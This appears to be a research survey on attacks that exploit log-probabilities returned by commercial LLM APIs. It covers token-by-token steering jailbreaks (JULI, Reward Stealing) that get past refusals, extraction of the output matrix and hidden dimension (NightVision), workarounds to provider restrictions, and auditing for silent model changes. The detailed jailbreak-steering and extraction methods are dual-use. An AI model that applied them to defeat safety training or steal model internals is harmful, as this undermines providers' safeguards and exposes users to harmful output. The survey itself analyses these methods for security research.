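In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) adjust the choice of every token. They ask the API for one token at a time and read the top five logprobs. A small neural network calculates a correction, which they add to the logprobs on their own computer. They then pick a token from the corrected list, append it to the reply and send the longer text back to the API. The attack needs returned logprobs and an API that will continue a partial reply. It doesn't use the API's logit bias setting, so removing that setting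 would not stop it.

A model that refuses a request may still give a high probability to tokens that would answer it, and the method relies on this. Wang and colleagues found that, for several models, more than 85% of the tokens in harmful reference answers were among the five most probable at their positions. A previous method needed the top 500, far more than commercial APIs return.

Working token by token costs more because the attacker resends the request and the growing reply with each call. A 500-token reply takes 500 calls and about 125,000 input tokens, plus the repeated request. That is still cheap at many models' prices.

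The attack's average harmfulness score on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.19 out of 5. Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of score is often too high, because the judging model tends to give high scores to replies that merely agree to help or contain gibberish. The result is good evidence that steering got past refusals on a commercial model from 2025, but weaker evidence that the replies were useful to an attacker.

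### The Reward Stealing Attack

Qian and colleagues published another steering attack in October 2026. Their correction comes from a model's safe behavior instead of examples of harmful answers. They collected the replies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to harmful requests and trained a reward model, which gives text a numerical score, to rate such replies highly. Since the replies are typically refusals, the reward model learns roughly what safety training encourages. The attack then reverses it. At each step, the attacker calculates an adjusted score for each likely token i:

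sᵢ = log pᵢ − αᵢ · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward for continuing the reply with that token, and αᵢ sets the strength of the correction. Tokens that lead toward a refusal have a high reward, so the subtraction makes them less likely. αᵢ is nearly zero for tokens that hardly affect the reward, which keeps the text fluent.

The attacker trains the reward model once and can reuse it. Qian and colleagues applied the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B to other open models, including Qwen and Gemma models, and to two commercial models whose API returned top-k logprobs. They compared their attack with GCG on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. An attack again counted as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

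| Model | Requests | GCG | Reward Stealing Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AdvBench | 52.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HarmBench | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5% | 15.5% |

Qian and colleagues give no success rates for unmodified requests on these two models, so it isn't clear how many replies would have lacked a refusal phrase anyway. It is also unclear from the severity ratings how harmful the replies were. For GPT-4o, the average was 1.21 on AdvBench, close to the minimum, but 2.39 on HarmBench. If refusals received a 1, a success rate of 15.5% would allow an average of at most 1.62 over all replies, so the 2.39 must either cover only some of the replies or be a mistake.

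The much lower rates on GPT-4o could mean that its safety training was stronger, or that a reward model learned from Llama fits it poorly. They don't show that GPT-4o resists logprob-based attacks in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on it with a customized prompt and a search, although they used a different judge and a smaller set of requests.

GPT-4o was more than two years old when the paper appeared, and GPT-3.5-turbo was older. The newest commercial models that researchers attacked with logprobs in these studies, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results don't show how well search or steering works on a commercial model released in 2026. The closest evidence on newer kinds of models comes from Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. Qian and colleagues succeeded against it in 43.2% of AdvBench cases and 54.5% of HarmBench cases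 by their refusal-phrase measure.

The answer for a current model also depends on what its API returns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* that earlier attacks that steer token choice need either the model's weights or numerical probabilities, so they don't work on an API that returns only text.

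## How providers restricted these outputs

OpenAI restricted its probability outputs in 2023 and 2024 by separating features that attackers had used together, and it later removed logprobs from models that reason before they answer. Google changed its API after the same disclosure that prompted OpenAI's 2024 change. Anthropic's API already returned no logprobs.

### Changes in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's API used to return logprobs for prompt tokens as well as generated ones. Customers got the prompt logprobs by combining the logprobs setting with echo, which repeats the prompt in the reply. An attacker could put a target string at the end of a prompt and read the logprob of every target token from a single call. Hayase and colleagues write in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that OpenAI removed the combination around September 2023. Customers could still use either setting alone.

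The change ended one-call scoring, but an attacker could still compute the same score by using logit bias, with one call per target token. For a 30-token prompt and a 10-token target, the old method took one call and about 40 tokens, while the workaround took ten calls and 355 tokens, roughly nine times as many tokens. Hayase and colleagues used this workaround in their attack on GPT-3.5.

OpenAI continued to offer logprobs for generated tokens and raised the maximum number returned per position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (December 2023) gave a maximum of five for chat models. The maximum was 20 by the time Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked GPT-4 models in 2024.

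The second restriction came on March 3, 2024, after Carlini and colleagues had told OpenAI about their attack. Until then, the returned logprobs included the effect of logit bias, so an attacker could lift any token into the visible list. A bias still affects which token the model picks, but the API now reports logprobs calculated before the bias is applied. In the three-token example, a bias of 10 on C makes the model choose C almost every time, but with k = 2 the API returns A at −0.051 and B at −3.051, as it would without the bias.

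This change stopped the reference-token method, which also ended query-efficient extraction of the output matrix and the original scoring methods used by Hayase and colleagues and by PAL. Attackers could still find logits by searching with bias alone, but this took about 15 times as many queries per logit. Hayase and colleagues confirm that this still worked in May 2024. The change did not stop attacks that need only ordinary top-k logprobs, such as the random search that raises the probability of a compliant first word.

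Google's PaLM 2 API was open to the same attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Google, like OpenAI, introduced defenses similar to those they propose, which range from removing logit bias to forbidding its use together with logprobs. Removing logit bias would have ended every attack that depends on it, but forbidding the combination would have still allowed the slower search, so it is unclear from their description how much protection Google gained.

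### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI has mostly stopped returning logprobs when they do. In 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logprobs and logit bias among the settings that reasoning models such as o3 didn't support. The list also included temperature and the penalties that discourage repetition.

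OpenAI partly restored logprobs in the models after GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported getting five logprobs per position from GPT-5.1 but only one from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Requests to those three models for two or more returned a server error. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

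These errors look more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI's API rejects a request for logprobs, it returns a specific message, "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", but the developers received a generic message to try again.

OpenAI was more explicit with GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that the model supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. According to the developer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, models in the GPT-6 family can return logprobs only if the customer sets the reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

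### What providers offer in late 2026

The table gives the latest evidence for each group of models. A dash means that the evidence doesn't cover that feature.

| Models | Logprobs | Maximum k | Logit bias | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | – | – | – | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | – | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | – | – | November 2026 |
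| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | −100 to 100 | 2025 (logprobs), 2026 (bias) |
| OpenAI reasoning models on Azure | No | None | No | 2025 |
| Other OpenAI models on Azure | Yes | 5 | – | April 2026 |
| Google's Gemini models before Gemini 4 | Yes | 20 | – | April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude models | No | None | No | 2025 (bias), April 2026 (logprobs) |
| xAI's Grok models | Yes | 8 | – | 2025 |
| DeepSeek's own API | Yes | 20 | – | 2025 |
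| Open Mistral and Qwen models on other companies' servers | On some servers | 20 | – | 2025 |

The entries for GPT-6 and for reasoning models on Azure come from the companies' documentation. OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-6.2, dated November 17, mentions neither feature. The range of biases for GPT-4.1 comes from OpenAI's general API documentation, and OpenAI warns that support differs between models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

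The April 2026 entries come from Liu, Evans and Xiong's *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). Their figure for Gemini predates Gemini 4, and access can also depend on which Google interface a customer uses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies whether providers secretly substitute one model for another, links to a section on logprobs in the documentation of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and was told in reply that this interface didn't support them yet.

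The figures for xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen come from the survey by Chauvin and colleagues, who requested logprobs through OpenRouter. For Mistral and Qwen, the survey shows what companies hosting the open models returned, which may differ from what the developers' own APIs offer.

Two papers from 2026 give conflicting accounts of what providers usually allow. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers return one logprob per generated token and no longer accept logit bias. Liu and colleagues treat a maximum of 20 logprobs as typical, but their table lists two APIs that return 20, one that returns 5, and two that return none.

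The OpenRouter survey supports neither account. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 returned logprobs, all with at least five per position. The other 77% returned none, so most endpoints in 2025 provided text without probabilities. The survey counts endpoints equally regardless of traffic, and most of them serve open models. The evidence for 2026 shows that the large closed providers are split between returning 20 logprobs and returning none. The clearest cases of a one-logprob limit are the OpenAI models that returned errors when asked for more.

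Ellis and colleagues' attack still applies to APIs that return more than one logprob, because a customer who can read 20 logprobs can do anything that a customer who can read only one can do.

### Stated and inferred reasons

The evidence of a security motive is strongest for the changes of early 2024. Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response to their attack. They had disclosed it to both companies, so they were well placed to know. Others are more tentative. Finlayson and colleagues write that OpenAI "appeared to" rely on the inefficiency of the remaining attack, and Ellis and colleagues say that providers restricted their APIs "perhaps" in response to the extraction papers.

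OpenAI removed prompt logprobs in 2023, before Carlini and colleagues realized in October of that year that their method would work on production APIs, so the removal can't have been a response to that disclosure. They cite it as an example of a common type of defense, but this is their interpretation, not a reason OpenAI gave.

OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for the GPT-6 Astra restriction. Protecting the output matrix is an unlikely reason, because several GPT-6 models still return logprobs when the customer turns reasoning off. A model normally uses the same output matrix whether it reasons or not, so an attacker could use the permitted setting. OpenAI withdrew custom temperatures at the same time, which suggests a wider decision to give customers less control over sampling. The company may still have had another security concern, such as competitors training on the probabilities of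 a reasoning model's answers.

### Simpler restrictions

Carlini and colleagues propose several policies that a provider could adopt without changing the model. The most direct is to remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues consider this effective because they know of no way to recover full lists of logprobs without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues are more cautious and warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could reveal logits over a series of queries. Removing logit bias also does not prevent random search if the API still returns top-k logprobs.

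A provider could instead replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens the model must not produce. This would preserve one common use of logit bias. Carlini and colleagues say it would also prevent their attack, but that depends on how the API calculates the returned logprobs. If the API returns five logprobs and recalculates them after applying the bans, an attacker can leave the top token unbanned as a reference, ban the four below it, and read the next four. Repeating this would recover 100,000 logits in about 25,000 calls, as many as the reference-token method takes with logit bias, although the attacker would have to make the calls for each prompt one after another.

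A short block-list prevents this. With at most 300 bans, the attacker can reach only the 305 most likely tokens for each prompt, too few to find a hidden dimension of 1,000 or more. The provider could also report logprobs calculated before the bans are applied, as OpenAI now does with logit bias. The attacker would then learn only the order of the tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that an attacker can still approximate the output matrix from such rankings, but collecting enough of them is impractical.

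A third policy lets customers use either logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same request. Carlini and colleagues say that access to both makes their attack ten times cheaper, though their measured query counts imply a factor of about 15. OpenAI's March 2024 change offers similar protection with less inconvenience. Developers can still ban a token and read logprobs in the same request, but the logprobs do not reflect the ban.

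Limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt is the hardest policy to operate. Carlini and colleagues suggest a limit of one-fifth of some chosen dimension, since each query reveals up to five logits. A limit of 1,000 would conceal any hidden dimension up to 5,000. The provider has to set the limit independently of the model's true dimension, because otherwise anyone who discovered the limit could work out the dimension.

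To limit biased queries per prompt, the provider would also have to store every customer's prompts. An attacker could open many accounts, so the limit would have to apply across all customers, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such shared records create privacy risks. A shared limit could also block an honest developer because strangers had used the same prompt. It would barely hinder a search for jailbreaks, because each candidate is a new prompt that needs only a few biased queries.

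Carlini and colleagues also consider watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but note that attackers have often evaded earlier systems of this kind.

### What honest users lose

Developers use logit bias to constrain what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues also cite work that uses it to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's token choices without access to its weights. A token block-list covers only the simplest of these uses. OpenAI's GPT-6 models offer Structured Outputs, which makes replies follow a format the developer specifies. This can replace logit bias for formatting, but it doesn't let a developer make one permitted word slightly more likely than another.

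Without logprobs, developers need more queries to measure how confident a model is. Suppose a developer asks a yes-or-no question, and the API returns a logprob of −0.22 for "Yes" and −1.61 for "No", which are probabilities of about 80% and 20%. The developer can then check the model's calibration by finding out whether about 80% of such answers are correct. If the API returns only text, the developer has to estimate the probabilities by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. After 100 replies, the estimate would still have a standard error of four percentage points.

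For a model that reasons before answering, asking the same question repeatedly may be a better measure than logprobs, even when logprobs are available. The logprob of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that attempt, and a second attempt might reach the opposite answer.

### Detecting silent changes

Customers can also use logprobs to check whether a provider has changed a model without notice. Such changes can cause unexpected failures for developers and make researchers' experiments unrepeatable. Chauvin and colleagues send the same one-letter prompt many times, requesting one token of output each time. For each token in the replies, they average the logprobs separately for an earlier and a later period. They then average the absolute differences between the two periods across all tokens. If a token is missing from one of the top-k lists, they assign it the lowest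 logprob in that list.

For example, suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.10, −2.40 and −5.00 in the first period and −0.12, −2.10 and −5.60 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.31. To test whether ordinary fluctuations could explain this, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the calculation many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an average difference of at least 0.31, the model has probably changed.

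Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to the weights or removing some of the weights. They compared their method with two text-only methods, one that tracks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compares the distributions of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

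| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected reliably | Annual cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Distribution of replies | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The logprob method's overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely, but its advantages in cost and in sensitivity to small changes are much clearer. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although all three methods struggled with LoRA, which changes a model's weights much less. The fluctuations were simulated by mixing in other customers' requests on one type of hardware, and a commercial service that spreads requests over different machines may be noisier.

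Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a change. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspicions. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

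To avoid false alarms, the live monitoring ignored any average shift of 1 or less. A shift of 1 means a token's probability changes by a factor of about 2.7, so the monitoring would have missed many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. It detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but OpenAI may still have changed those models. The method also can't tell a new model from a new hidden prompt or different hardware.

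Providers can make this kind of auditing more expensive without removing logprobs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the table, that would raise the annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.72, still far less than either text-only method. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so an auditor has to use one of the more expensive text-only methods. DailyBench, a public effort to test five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

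### The case for exposure

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should treat the exposure of a model's outputs as a feature. Customers have more reason to trust a provider if they can detect changes to its model, and a provider can prove its model's identity using the set of logit lists the model can produce. The researchers see little harm in this exposure, partly because attackers could already copy models or reconstruct prompts by slower means.

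An auditor could learn more from full lists of logits than from the top few logprobs, because the full lists can show whether the output matrix has changed. A change confined to a few dimensions would suggest LoRA, although Finlayson and colleagues leave an efficient test for this to future work. They also acknowledge that a company reselling someone else's model could avoid identification by fine-tuning it slightly.

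They underestimate the harm in two ways. They write that learning the dimension doesn't let a competitor fully recover the output matrix, but Carlini and colleagues recovered it up to a linear transformation from the same kind of data. Making a known attack more efficient can also matter a great deal, because far more people can afford an attack that costs cents than one that costs thousands of dollars.

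Chauvin and colleagues' work also weakens the case for exposing full lists of logprobs. Collecting 4,096 full lists from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $512, whereas an auditor can watch for changes for 14 cents a year using top-k logprobs and no logit bias. OpenAI's 2024 change therefore preserved cheap auditing while making the output matrix harder to steal. Removing logprobs altogether, as with GPT-6 Astra, prevents that auditing and mainly adds protection against attackers who use the top few logprobs to search for jailbreaks.

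## Estimating model size from one log-probability per token

The attacks on the output matrix used logit bias to get chosen tokens into the API's output. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate a model's hidden dimension without logit bias or a top-k list, using only the logprob of each token the model samples. Their attack, NightVision, combines the estimated hidden dimension with response times to estimate the model's number of layers and parameters. The results are approximate, and the attack needs far more queries than the 2024 methods. They tested it only on open-weight models, so its accuracy on commercial APIs is unknown.

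### Collecting logprobs by sampling

The attacker can't choose which token's logprob to read, so they send the same prompt many times and record the logprob of each new token. Each token needs to appear only once because the API returns its logprob directly, so further samples help only if they produce new tokens.

Most prompts are unsuitable because the same few likely tokens keep recurring. Ellis and colleagues look for prompts after which no next token is very likely. They start with five random characters from scripts and symbol sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, which rarely occur together in training data. They then change one character at a time, keeping changes that lower the probability of the most likely next token. The attack uses the best 20,000 prompts from this search.

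A temperature of 2 flattens the predictions further, but not enough to make up for a poor prompt. With one good prompt, raising the temperature cut the share of probability held by the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%. With a poor prompt, the share fell from 95% to 34%.

The attacker arranges the logprobs in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. Many cells are empty, and the attacker repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of empty cells until none remain. The four-token model with two hidden dimensions, used earlier to explain the attack on the output matrix, might give this table:

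| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.63 | −2.63 | −1.63 | −0.63 |
| 2 | −1.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −2.92 |
| 3 | −2.44 | −1.44 | −0.44 | Not seen |

A third of column D is empty, compared with a quarter of row 3, so the attacker deletes column D. Each remaining token has a logprob for every remaining prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set.

The common set in this example is too small. The unknown constants in the logprobs can add one dimension to the model's two, so the table may have a rank of three. But any table with three columns has a rank of at most three, so the attacker can't tell whether more tokens would have revealed more dimensions. For a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, the attacker needs more than 4,097 common tokens and at least as many prompts.

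### Why the number of samples grows so large

Suppose a prompt makes all V tokens in the vocabulary equally likely. The chance that a particular token appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ. To join a strict common set, it has to appear under all D prompts, so the expected size of the set is

V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᴰ

The table applies this formula to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts.

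| Samples per prompt | Chance that a token appears under one prompt | Expected tokens seen under all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 99.33% | Practically 0 |
| 700,000 | 99.91% | Fewer than 1 |
| 875,000 | 99.984% | 4,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 40,300 |

With 500,000 samples per prompt, the attacker has seen more than 99% of the vocabulary under each prompt, but the missing tokens differ between prompts, so hardly any token has been seen under all 20,000. The set of tokens seen under every prompt becomes useful only when the chance of missing a token under any one prompt is close to 1 in 20,000. At 875,000 samples per prompt, the attack takes 17.5 billion API calls.

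Real models spread probability less evenly across tokens, which raises the number of samples needed. If only 50,000 of the tokens have a probability of at least one in a million under every prompt, the same reasoning gives about 9 million samples per prompt to guarantee an expected 4,096 tokens that appear under every prompt. Deleting the most troublesome prompts lowers the number, because a token then has to appear only under the prompts that remain. Ellis and colleagues stopped at 1 million samples per prompt, or 20 billion calls and about 800 billion tokens per model.

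An API that returned 20 logprobs per position would hardly help the attacker, because the 20 most likely tokens after a given prompt are the same every time. The attacker would still have to wait for the other tokens to be sampled.

### Reading the dimension from a smooth curve

The next step adapts the singular value decomposition that Carlini and colleagues used on full lists of logits. Their singular values dropped sharply at the hidden dimension, but those in the NightVision data fell gradually, with no single gap separating the model's dimensions from the rounding errors. These errors are large because the models computed their outputs in a 16-bit format with about three decimal digits of precision.

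Ellis and colleagues take the arctangent of each eigenvalue, which here is the square of a singular value. This compresses large values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. Eigenvalues of 1,000 and 10 become 1.57 and 1.47, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. The large eigenvalues then form a plateau, after which the curve slopes down into the noise. The algorithm finds a stretch of the curve likely to contain the plateau's edge and picks the point in it where the curve bends downward most sharply. It rounds that point's position up to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such dimensions.

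For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the algorithm narrowed the search to positions 3,585 to 4,730. The sharpest bend was a few positions from the true dimension of 4,096.

The algorithm's settings, including the eigenvalue sizes at which its search starts and stops, are the same for every model. Ellis and colleagues chose them using seven other open models. The amount of noise depends on the numerical format and the size of the table, so these settings might not suit a provider that runs its models at a different precision.

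### Accuracy on 32 open models

Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 models from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families. The models had between 135 million and 30 billion parameters and hidden dimensions between 576 and 4,096. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, a 23% error would give an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040.

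Raw estimates are rounded up to a multiple of 128, so an estimate can count as "exactly right" without matching the true dimension. For a true dimension of 4,096, any raw estimate from 3,969 to 4,096 counts. Rounding also makes an exact answer impossible for SmolLM2 135M, whose dimension of 576 isn't a multiple of 128.

The errors were larger on the models most like commercial ones. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in the dimension was about 40%. The hardest cases, dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, had errors of 49% to 64%. (A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token.) With Llama 3.1 8B, even the maximum budget produced too few common tokens. The algorithm searched for the edge between positions 1,655 and 3,077, but the true dimension is 4,096, so its estimate had to be too low. When the common set is this small, the estimate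 is at best a lower limit.

Mixture-of-experts models had an average error of just 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that their outputs reveal all the dimensions sooner because each token passes through fewer parameters. A simpler explanation is that all of these models had dimensions of 2,048 or less. Smaller dimensions need fewer common tokens, and small dense models also reached their final accuracy sooner. The tests included no mixture-of-experts model with a dimension of 4,096, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

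### Depth and parameter count from response times

Logprobs reveal nothing directly about how many layers lie below the output matrix, so Ellis and colleagues turn to response times. A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates its reply token by token. With a long prompt and a one-token reply, prefill takes most of the time. In each layer, the model compares every prompt token with the others, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. For very long prompts, the response time is roughly

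T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt length in tokens and d the hidden dimension. The attacker times models whose dimensions and depths are known to find β, which reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and the fixed delay α. The attacker then times the target at several prompt lengths and solves for L.

For example, suppose a known model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and the target also has 4,096 dimensions. If the target's response time grows 1.25 times as fast with the square of the prompt length, it has about 40 layers. Because the attacker can infer only the product of L and d from the timings, an error in the dimension d causes an error in the estimated depth L. If the attacker mistakenly thinks the target has 3,072 dimensions, the same measurement implies 53 layers.

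To get the parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the model is built like Llama 3 8B, unless they have its actual proportions on file. The formula is then approximately

P ≈ 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²

The first term covers the input and output matrices, and the second covers the layers. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which matches the true count. If the estimated dimension were 25% too low, the estimated depth would be a third too high and the parameter count 25% too low.

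For models with more than 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues report an average error of about 53% for both depth and parameter count. Their more detailed figures are hard to reconcile with this. In the combined test, which used the estimated dimension, the errors were about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. When the dimension was assumed known, both errors were about 50%, although knowing the dimension should have made the depth estimate more accurate. Among the best individual results, the estimates for Qwen2.5 7B were off by about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count.

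The failures show how much the method depends on long prompts and a familiar design:

- For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%, because prefill took too small a share of the response time.
- Granite 3.0 8B accepts at most 4,096 tokens. By the rule that Ellis and colleagues use to choose prompt lengths, the quadratic term starts to dominate at around 14,600 tokens for this model.
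- The Qwen3.5 models followed a different line from the others, because many of their layers use a form of attention whose cost grows in proportion to the prompt's length, not its square.

The formula could also greatly underestimate the total size of an unfamiliar mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses about 3.4 billion of them per token. With Llama's proportions, the formula would give 3.2 billion, which is close to the active number but only about a tenth of the total. Ellis and colleagues could use known proportions for many of the open models, but an attacker wouldn't know the proportions of a secret one.

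More queries don't solve these problems. The timing stage used only 10 million tokens, and using more barely improved its results for the bigger models. The remaining error comes mostly from the simplified formula, so it would persist even if the API's response times were perfectly regular.

Commercial APIs would also be harder to time. Ellis and colleagues ran each model on one GPU and sent it one request at a time. They did test transfer between Nvidia's H200 and A100 GPUs, and the average error stayed around 50%. Their correction compares the target's speed with that of other models on the same platform, and it works only if those models are, on average, about as deep as the reference models. They haven't tested it under the mixed traffic of a commercial service. Prompt caching could also distort the timings, because their test prompts repeat a fixed passage and a provider that stores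 results from earlier prompts could skip much of the work the attacker is trying to measure.

### How much more it costs

Finding the hidden dimension typically took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. Ellis and colleagues calculate that this is 12 to 190 times the cost of the attack by Carlini and colleagues, though the actual difference is larger.

The comparison covers only the 23 model configurations for which NightVision came within 30% of the true dimension. The others didn't reach that accuracy within the maximum budget, so they have no ratio. Even in the 23 included configurations, NightVision's estimate can be off by up to 30%, while the attack it is compared with finds the dimension almost exactly.

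The larger distortion is in the baseline, where Ellis and colleagues assume that the 2024 attacker recovers one logit per query for every token in the vocabulary. Stealing the output matrix requires logits for every token, but finding the dimension requires them for only slightly more than d tokens, and the reference-token method recovered four per query.

The next table compares these attacks for a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000. The NightVision row uses the median budget across the models tested, most of which had fewer dimensions. The costs are based on about 39 input tokens and one output token per query, at OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Luna of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

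| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, one logit per query, whole vocabulary | 410 million | $1,800 |
| Logit bias, one logit per query, 4,096 tokens | 17 million | $74 |
| Logit bias, four logits per query, 4,096 tokens | 4.2 million | $18 |
| NightVision | 10 billion | $44,000 |

The baseline that Ellis and colleagues chose thus uses about 98 times as many tokens as the most efficient 2024 attack for recovering the dimension. For OLMo 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 100,000, they report that NightVision used about 33 times as many tokens as their baseline. That is about 3,200 times as many as the most efficient 2024 attack.

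GPT-6 Luna is a plausible target for this calculation because, according to OpenAI, it supports both logprobs and the custom temperature the attack needs when reasoning is off. The attack wouldn't work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, offers Luna at half price through Flex, a service OpenAI is phasing out. Using Flex would reduce Luna's median budget from $44,000 to $22,000. On GPT-6 Sol, which costs 20 times as much as Luna, the median budget would be about $880,000. All these figures assume that Luna and Sol need no more samples than the open models did. A larger hidden dimension would raise the cost.

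A well-funded competitor could afford $44,000, but the number of calls is a bigger obstacle. At 1,000 per second, 10 billion calls would take 116 days. If the provider changed the model's weights during that time, the table would mix logprobs from two models.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient attack may exist. Using fewer prompts might reduce the number of calls. If tokens were equally likely, 5,000 prompts would need about 736,000 samples each to yield 4,200 common tokens, for a total of 3.7 billion calls instead of 17.5 billion. But real predictions are uneven, and an attacker who starts with fewer prompts can discard fewer of them.

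### Estimating size from text

An attacker who wants only the parameter count may not need logprobs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates it from how many facts a model knows. The paper argues that general benchmarks are poor guides to size because newer models achieve the same scores with far fewer parameters. It cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on reasoning tasks. The paper also describes a method from the research group Epoch AI that infers size from a model's speed and price, with an acknowledged uncertainty of at least a factor of two. NightVision's average error of 65% on larger models is hardly better, since an estimate 65% too low is off by a factor of nearly three.

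In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measures how accurately models reproduce passages from well-known texts. One version of the method tests which of two models is larger, and another converts the accuracy into a parameter count. Both gave reliable lower limits on open models. Nikolić also applied them to closed commercial models, which Ellis and colleagues did not do with NightVision. The results reflected the order of models within companies' product lines and suggested that some developers had greatly increased their models' size between generations while others had kept it below a ceiling.

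These methods estimate only a model's total size. NightVision can estimate the hidden dimension, which is more specific, on an API where neither the 2024 attacks nor the text-based methods can. Hiding the remaining logprob would block that estimate, but it wouldn't keep the model's approximate size secret.

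## Prompt search without returned probabilities

An attacker who can't read logprobs can still search for a prompt if something else shows whether each change helps. In 2025, one group used the target model's own comparisons of pairs of inputs, and another used the training loss from a fine-tuning service. On text tasks, comparisons worked about as well as logprobs, but on images they usually worked much worse. Few of the tests changed only the attacker's access, so the results give only a rough idea of how much withholding logprobs hinders an attacker.

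### Asking the model to compare

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ratings of its own confidence were too coarse to guide a search, so they asked the model to compare inputs instead. After each random change to an input, the attacker asks the target model whether the old or new version comes closer to the goal, and continues from the version it picks. The comparison is useful even when both versions would fail.

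Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, against its logits. When the model wrongly preferred the new image, the two images were nearly equal by their logits. More often it rejected an improvement, which slows the search without sending it in the wrong direction. A smaller model from the same family, with 3 billion parameters, always chose the first image, even after the researchers swapped the order.

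### Results on text

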